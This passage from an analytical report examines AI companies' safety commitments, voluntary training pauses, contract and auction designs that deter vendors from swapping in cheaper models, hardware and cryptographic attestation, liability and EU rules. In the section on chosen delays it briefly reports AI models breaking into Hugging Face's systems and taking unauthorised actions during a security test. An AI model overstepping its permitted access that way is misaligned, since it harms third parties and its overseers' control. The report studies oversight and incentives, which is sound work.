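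xAI's defence is weaker, because a coding model that acts on its own may do more damage by lying than one that only chats. In Google's case, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. She does not establish this.

No company said in these replies that it was responding to a lax rival. OpenAI and xAI disputed the scope of their rules, and Google said it had done the tests. A company that can interpret its own rule narrowly, or rewrite it as Anthropic did, has little need for a clause about rivals and the disclosure that comes with it. The Midas Project looks for departures from the rules and does not count releases that followed them, so its cases cannot show how common departures are or whether competition caused them.

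A developer can break its voluntary safety policy without breaking the law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose, which Gallagher considers much thinner than its main policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate legal framework, though it describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

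### Shorter tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes April 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company was also relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, but had not abandoned human testing.

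Automation makes the length of a review hard to interpret. A computer may run tests overnight that once took people weeks, but people may notice problems that the automated tests don't cover. To find out whether the shorter reviews were worse, someone would have to plant the same faults in several models and compare how many each kind of review found.

Testing less often can improve the quality of the tests. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In the same review, the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds, though it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The longer interval also saved Anthropic work, so its explanation is plausible but not conclusive.

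### Staff who left in protest

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that he said the people building advanced AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and estimated the risk at more than 10% within ten years. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, while Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk.

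David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

The Financial Times had already reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

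Insiders can see decisions that outsiders cannot, so their complaints deserve some weight. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and neither departure shows that a company dropped a particular safeguard because of a rival.

### Delays that the companies chose

Both companies have also slowed down to their own disadvantage. In the summer of 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new precautions both to this incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, was exceptionally good at hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*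 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the extra monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the model the company's first Critical rating for hacking, which required stronger safeguards before release.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

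These pauses followed serious failures, so they show that companies respond to new evidence. They are weaker evidence of how careful a company will be when nothing has gone wrong. A later delay is better evidence of that. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would use up half the lead of a developer three months ahead of its rivals. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and it has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI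 models to improve safety*).

Anthropic took these steps without waiting for rivals to match them, although its policy did not clearly require it to. This counts against the view that competition always forces companies to do the minimum. Some precautions may even help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. Amodei has an interest in this account, but it describes how competition for staff could raise standards even if customers never notice.

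Public attention may also have helped. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Amodei believes a commercial race to the bottom is real. He and more than 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary, and both companies endorsed the letter. Adler welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, because each company still decides for itself when to stop and for how long.

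## Contracts, audits and rules that make quality pay

Buyers and governments can give vendors a financial reason to work carefully by paying for results, checking which model answered, or making someone liable for harm. Most of these remedies address only one of the three ways of cutting costs, and some make another of the three more tempting.

### When paying per success favours the cheaper model

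Paying only for successful work can fail to stop a vendor from substituting a worse model, even though the worse model succeeds less often. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can happen when the buyer is free to leave at any time, as most buyers of AI services are.

Take a company that wants one software bug fixed. It resends the task until a fix works, pays a set fee for that fix and stops. The vendor can use a strong model, which succeeds with probability p and costs c_H per attempt, or a weak one, which succeeds with probability q and costs c_L. It collects one fee either way, so its profit depends only on the average cost of reaching the first success, which is c_H/p or c_L/q. The weak model is more profitable whenever

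p·c_L < q·c_H.

The paper applies this to two Claude models, using results from a public leaderboard of coding agents.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Average attempts per fix | Average cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61% | $27.03 | 1.6 | $44.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | $8.05 | 2.0 | $16.10 |

A vendor paid per fix would make $28 more by using Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the same incentive exists whenever costs differ by a larger ratio than success rates do. In July, OpenAI's most expensive GPT‑5.6 model cost 25 times as much per token as its cheapest. If those prices are proportional to the vendor's costs and both models use the same number of tokens, the expensive one would have to succeed more than 25 times as often to be worth using.

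If failed attempts are harmless and easy to spot, the buyer loses only a little time, and Sonnet is the sensible choice. Opus would be cheaper for the buyer and vendor combined only if each failure cost the buyer more than about $78. The buyer faces a greater risk when its tests miss bad fixes, or when a bug is so hard that the weaker model fails every time.

Other simple contracts fail too. A flat fee per task pays the vendor the same for either model, so the vendor keeps whatever it saves by using the weak one. For a fixed number of tasks, the cheapest contract that makes the strong model worthwhile for the vendor pays one large sum if every task succeeds. But a buyer who leaves after the first failure never pays that sum. A vendor that expects this will use the weak model from the start.

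### Paying on the whole record

Velasevic and colleagues propose judging the vendor on its whole record whenever the buyer leaves. After each task, the buyer updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results so far would be if the weak model had produced them than if the strong one had. The ratio starts at 1. For the two Claude models, each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The vendor receives its payment only if the ratio is 1 or less when the buyer leaves.

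The vendor is paid after two successes and one failure, when the ratio is 0.86, but gets nothing after one of each, when it is 1.05. Over a long contract, the vendor has to succeed on about 56% of tasks to be paid, roughly halfway between the two models' success rates.

No other contract that works however the buyer might leave has a smaller maximum payment, but that payment can still be large. On a single task, using Sonnet instead of Opus saves the vendor $18.98 and lowers its chance of success by only 11 percentage points, so the reward for success has to be at least $18.98/0.11, or about $173. A vendor that used Opus would then collect $105 on average for $27 of work. A longer record makes it much easier to tell which model the vendor used. If the buyer were certain to stay for 100 tasks, a bonus of about $26 per task, on top of a fixed fee for the vendor's costs, would remove the temptation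 to use Sonnet.

An honest vendor can also lose its payment through bad luck. The buyer can limit that risk to one in ten by withholding payment only if the ratio exceeds 10, but the payment then has to be larger. Buyers who don't know which weaker model the vendor might use can run a similar test against the success rate the vendor promised.

Velasevic and colleagues assume that the buyer can dictate such terms, alone or with others. A hospital chain may be able to, but a small retailer probably can't. The contract also rewards only what the buyer measures. If a hidden cut saves the vendor 1 cent per conversation and adds one serious error per 1,000, a $10 penalty per error is enough to deter it, provided the buyer finds every error. If the buyer finds only one in fifty, the penalty has to be $500, which a vendor earning $1 per resolved query is unlikely to accept.

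### What it costs to check

Good checks also cost money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) design contracts in which the buyer first looks at a cheap signal and then decides whether to pay for a better one.

In one test, a vendor could answer questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The buyer could cheaply check whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, then pay more to have a person judge whether it beat an answer from another model. The best contract paid 3 cents for a long answer without human review. It sent every short answer to a person and paid 47 cents if that person preferred it. This worked because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than the stronger GPT-4o, so a good short answer was evidence of the better model. Assuming a good answer was worth $2, the buyer gained an average of $1.00 per question,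 14% more than under the best contract without a second check.

The vendor in this test could choose only among three models. A real vendor that knew the rule could instruct a cheap model to keep its answers short, and the buyer would then have to redesign the contract. Finding the best contract is computationally hard in general, but manageable if the vendor has few models or the two signals are independent.

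Checking work can cost as much as the buyer and vendor together gain from doing it well. If good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the vendor $1, a check costing $1 leaves nothing to gain. In theory, the buyer could bring the average cost of checking close to zero by checking very rarely and promising an enormous reward when the result is good, but no vendor would want a one-in-a-million chance of being paid $1 million. Saig and colleagues show that the problem goes away if checks can only lower the payment, as when an inspector finds a security hole in code that had seemed fine.

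### Setting vendors against one another

A buyer that cannot afford elaborate checks can judge each vendor against its rivals. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-phase procedure.

1. The buyer sends each vendor a trial batch and calculates the average value of its answers minus their price.
2. The buyer tells the best vendor the runner-up's score and gives it most of the remaining requests, as long as it keeps roughly to that score.
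3. If the winner has kept to the score, it gets a further batch that the buyer does not check. The other vendors each get one too.
4. Every vendor may get another unchecked batch, whose size depends on its trial results in a way that makes honesty in the trial pay.

The last two phases deliberately let vendors cheat by answering with their cheapest model and billing for the longest possible reply. The prospect of this reward keeps them honest in the earlier phases. With a million requests and one typical setting, each trial batch would contain 1,000 requests, so the unchecked batches should be a small share of the total.

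If the best vendor could give the buyer a gain of 10 cents per request and the runner-up 8 cents, the buyer can count on about 8, because the winner can lower its quality until the buyer gets no more than that. Cao and colleagues prove that no procedure in their model can guarantee much more over many requests. But they assume that an honest vendor only breaks even, so a vendor can profit only by cheating. In Klein and Leffler's account of reputation, a vendor with a healthy margin risks losing future profit if it cheats, so a buyer may be able to get better service from it.

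The procedure gives little protection if the runner-up is poor. It also depends on how well the buyer can score the answers, so it is better at catching a weak model than a missing safeguard.

### Paying more for hard cases

These contracts deal with substitution but do nothing to stop cream-skimming, and paying per success encourages it. The standard remedy is to pay more for harder cases.

The support agent described earlier resolved 30% of hard cases at 50 cents per attempt, while a cheaper model resolved 10% at 5 cents. The table shows the vendor's average profit per hard case at different prices.

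| Price per hard case resolved | Strong model | Cheap model | Vendor's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | −$0.20 | $0.05 | Cheap model |
| $2.00 | $0.10 | $0.15 | Cheap model |
| $2.40 | $0.22 | $0.19 | Strong model |

A fee of $2 per hard result solves the selection problem but creates a substitution problem, because the vendor accepts hard cases and handles them badly. The strong model earns the vendor more only when that fee is above $2.25. The buyer can afford a fee that high by paying less for easy cases. At 80 cents per easy result and $2.40 per hard one, the buyer still pays $72 in fees for 100 cases, and the vendor earns the most by using the strong model on all the hard cases.

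If the vendor decides which cases are hard, it gains $1.60 each time it labels a solved easy case as hard. The buyer should therefore classify cases itself, using facts recorded before the vendor sees the case, such as the topic and whether the customer has written before. Even then, the vendor can pick the easiest cases within the hard group, for the same reason that adjusted hospital payments never fully prevented selection.

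Reporting on every case received is simpler and addresses much of the problem, because a vendor can no longer raise its success rate by turning away hard cases. A contract can require four monthly counts: cases received, attempted, handed to staff, and still resolved after, say, 30 days. Handovers need a separate count because a vendor that lost money on each handover would have a reason to attempt cases it should decline.

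### Proving which model answered

Statistical tests of an endpoint's answers can miss a substitute model that is a quantized version of the original or is used only occasionally. Hardware attestation lets the buyer check the model using the chip that runs it. The vendor loads the model into a part of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and the model's weights and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that the developer has published. If the vendor has swapped or quantized the model, the fingerprints will not match.

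*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead at about 20% on one of Nvidia's chips. For a vendor that charges $1 for work costing 80 cents, that adds 16 cents, which is most of its profit. Only certain Nvidia chips support this kind of protection, so vendors that use processors from Google, Amazon or Huawei would have to redesign their systems at considerable expense. Buyers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The fingerprint covers only what runs inside the protected area, so a vendor could still lower the reasoning effort, drop the start of a long conversation or remove a filter if the signed record leaves these out.

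Cryptography can verify which model produced an answer without special chips. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a vendor commit to a model in advance and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists secret model substitution by a routing service among the problems it could solve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which no vendor could afford for every answer.

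A vendor saves little unless it cheats often, so an auditor may need proof for only a small random sample of answers. If the overhead is all computing, proving one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total. In the method that Guo and colleagues developed, the auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and the vendor learns only afterwards which answers it has to prove. The proof shows how far the model's calculations strayed from those of the full-precision version. It doesn't require an exact match, since hardware running the promised model also produces small variations, but a pattern of large deviations indicates a substitute. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

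The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how often the vendor cheats, not on how many requests it handles. If a check exposes only 1% of false answers and the vendor cheats on one request in ten, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If it cheats on one in a hundred, the auditor needs about 30,000. The researchers assume that a vendor who cheats does so on at least 10% of requests, and that the vendor takes part in the audit. The anonymous resellers with the worst record have no reason to take part.

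Auditors can also check bills. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that vendors give a trusted third party details of how each answer was generated, so that a vendor cannot bill for seven tokens when the model produced four.

### Bids that count quality as well as price

When buyers cannot see quality, an auction won by the lowest bidder tends to favour careless vendors. Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993) analyses an alternative in which vendors offer both a quality and a price, and the buyer scores each bid.

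In the earlier example, careful support cost 8 to supply and was worth 12 to the customer, while careless support cost 3 and was worth 4. If the score is value minus price, a careful vendor can offer up to 4 points and a careless one up to 1, so the careful vendor wins. If it only has to match the runner-up's score, it charges 11 when all its rivals are careless and 8 when one is careful too. Che found that a buyer does best by giving quality somewhat less weight than its value to the buyer warrants, because full weight would leave the most efficient vendor with too much of the gain.

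A careless vendor that persuades the buyer its service is worth 12 can bid just over 3 and win. Scoring therefore helps only with quality that the buyer can verify or enforce. If a tender awards points for a well-written safety policy, the buyer may choose a vendor that writes well but doesn't provide a safer service.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform that measures quality as it operates. It sends a user's requests to several vendors, scores the answers and excludes vendors whose average score falls below the user's minimum. It then sends more and more requests to the cheapest vendor that qualifies and pays it what the second-cheapest would cost. In the paper's illustration, two vendors with equally good models charge 6 and 7 cents per token, although their costs are 1 and 4 cents. The user would pay 4 cents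 on the platform instead of 6.

In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, the winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the minimum quality. The margin also depends on how close the nearest rival is, and if only one vendor qualifies, it receives the highest payment the platform allows. Vendors have no reason to exceed the minimum, and one with a good average can still fail badly once in a thousand requests. The design could make price competition safer for a buyer who wants correct mathematics, but it would do little for the victims of a fraudster who uses the model.

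### Liability and minimum standards

Liability is the remedy that fits harm to outsiders because it makes the vendor or its customer pay for that harm. Imagine a filter that costs 1 cent per conversation and prevents one $500 fraud in every 20,000 conversations. It saves victims an average of 2.5 cents per conversation, more than it costs, but a vendor that never pays for fraud saves 1 cent per conversation by removing it. If the vendor has to compensate every victim, it keeps the filter. If only one victim in five can show that the model contributed to the loss, the vendor expects to pay half a cent per conversation in compensation, so it removes the filter.

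Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what a vendor can pay. A start-up with $1 million loses no more from $50 million in damages than from $1 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk and charge careless vendors more. But insurers usually learn from past claims, and there are few for new kinds of disaster.

Minimum standards avoid both problems because they apply before anyone gets hurt. For example, a regulator could require that any version of a model offered to the public refuse a set share of dangerous requests. That would catch a quantized version that had lost its refusals, even if nobody could trace a crime to it. But somebody has to inspect the models, and the New York garages passed too many cars despite state licences and thousands of audits. It also matters which firms a standard covers. In the formal models discussed earlier, a weak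 standard that applied only to product makers could lead developers to do less, and correct liability did not stop two firms from racing each other to release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Customers cannot inspect a developer's internal safety work, so they depend on others to do it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it calls employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

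In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which an evaluator trying to please the company would probably have left out.

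The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, which by METR's own account often had several plausible interpretations.

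Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the access began that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The November review partly answers the charge of closeness, but not the point about revocation. That point undermines Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

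OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside assessments covered deception, evasion of oversight, help with planning laboratory work, and hacking, among other risks. These assessments supplemented OpenAI's own tests under its Preparedness Framework. Tests of a model reveal little about whether the company follows its own safety rules. Embedded evaluators are meant to check that.

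If developers choose their evaluators, evaluators competing for access could become lenient, as credit rating agencies may have done. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers. Evaluators could then write strict reports without losing income or their next assignment.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

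These duties fall mainly on the developer. Under Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Quantization uses far less, so a host that sells a 4-bit version with weaker refusals probably doesn't take them on.

A revised European directive on product liability covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. This eases the problem of tracing harm, but the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it probably does little for someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud.

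Neither the AI Act nor the directive targets vendors that take only easy work or hosts that swap models. A vendor that sells GPT-5 and serves something else is already breaking its contract, and probably the law on deceptive trade. Better detection of swapped models would help more than another ban.

### Small vendors and ageing rules

Fixed requirements burden small companies most. An audit costing $500,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue of a vendor that earns $5 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $5 billion. That expense could drive out careful small vendors along with careless ones and leave buyers with fewer vendors to compare. But if small vendors were exempt, a newcomer could win business by offering a less safe model.

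Attaching the test to the model version instead of the company could reduce the burden. If one laboratory tested an exact version, every host that proved it was running that version could rely on the result. A host that made its own quantized copy would have to pay for a new test. This would reward hosts for using well-tested versions and give attestation a second purpose.

Rules can also lock vendors into the methods that were in use when the rules were written. If a law had required Anthropic's first misuse filter, vendors would still have to use it, even though its replacement needs far less computing and appears to work at least as well. A rule that limits how often attacks may succeed leaves vendors free to find cheaper methods. But vendors will train their systems to pass any test they can predict, so the regulator has to keep the test questions secret and change them often.
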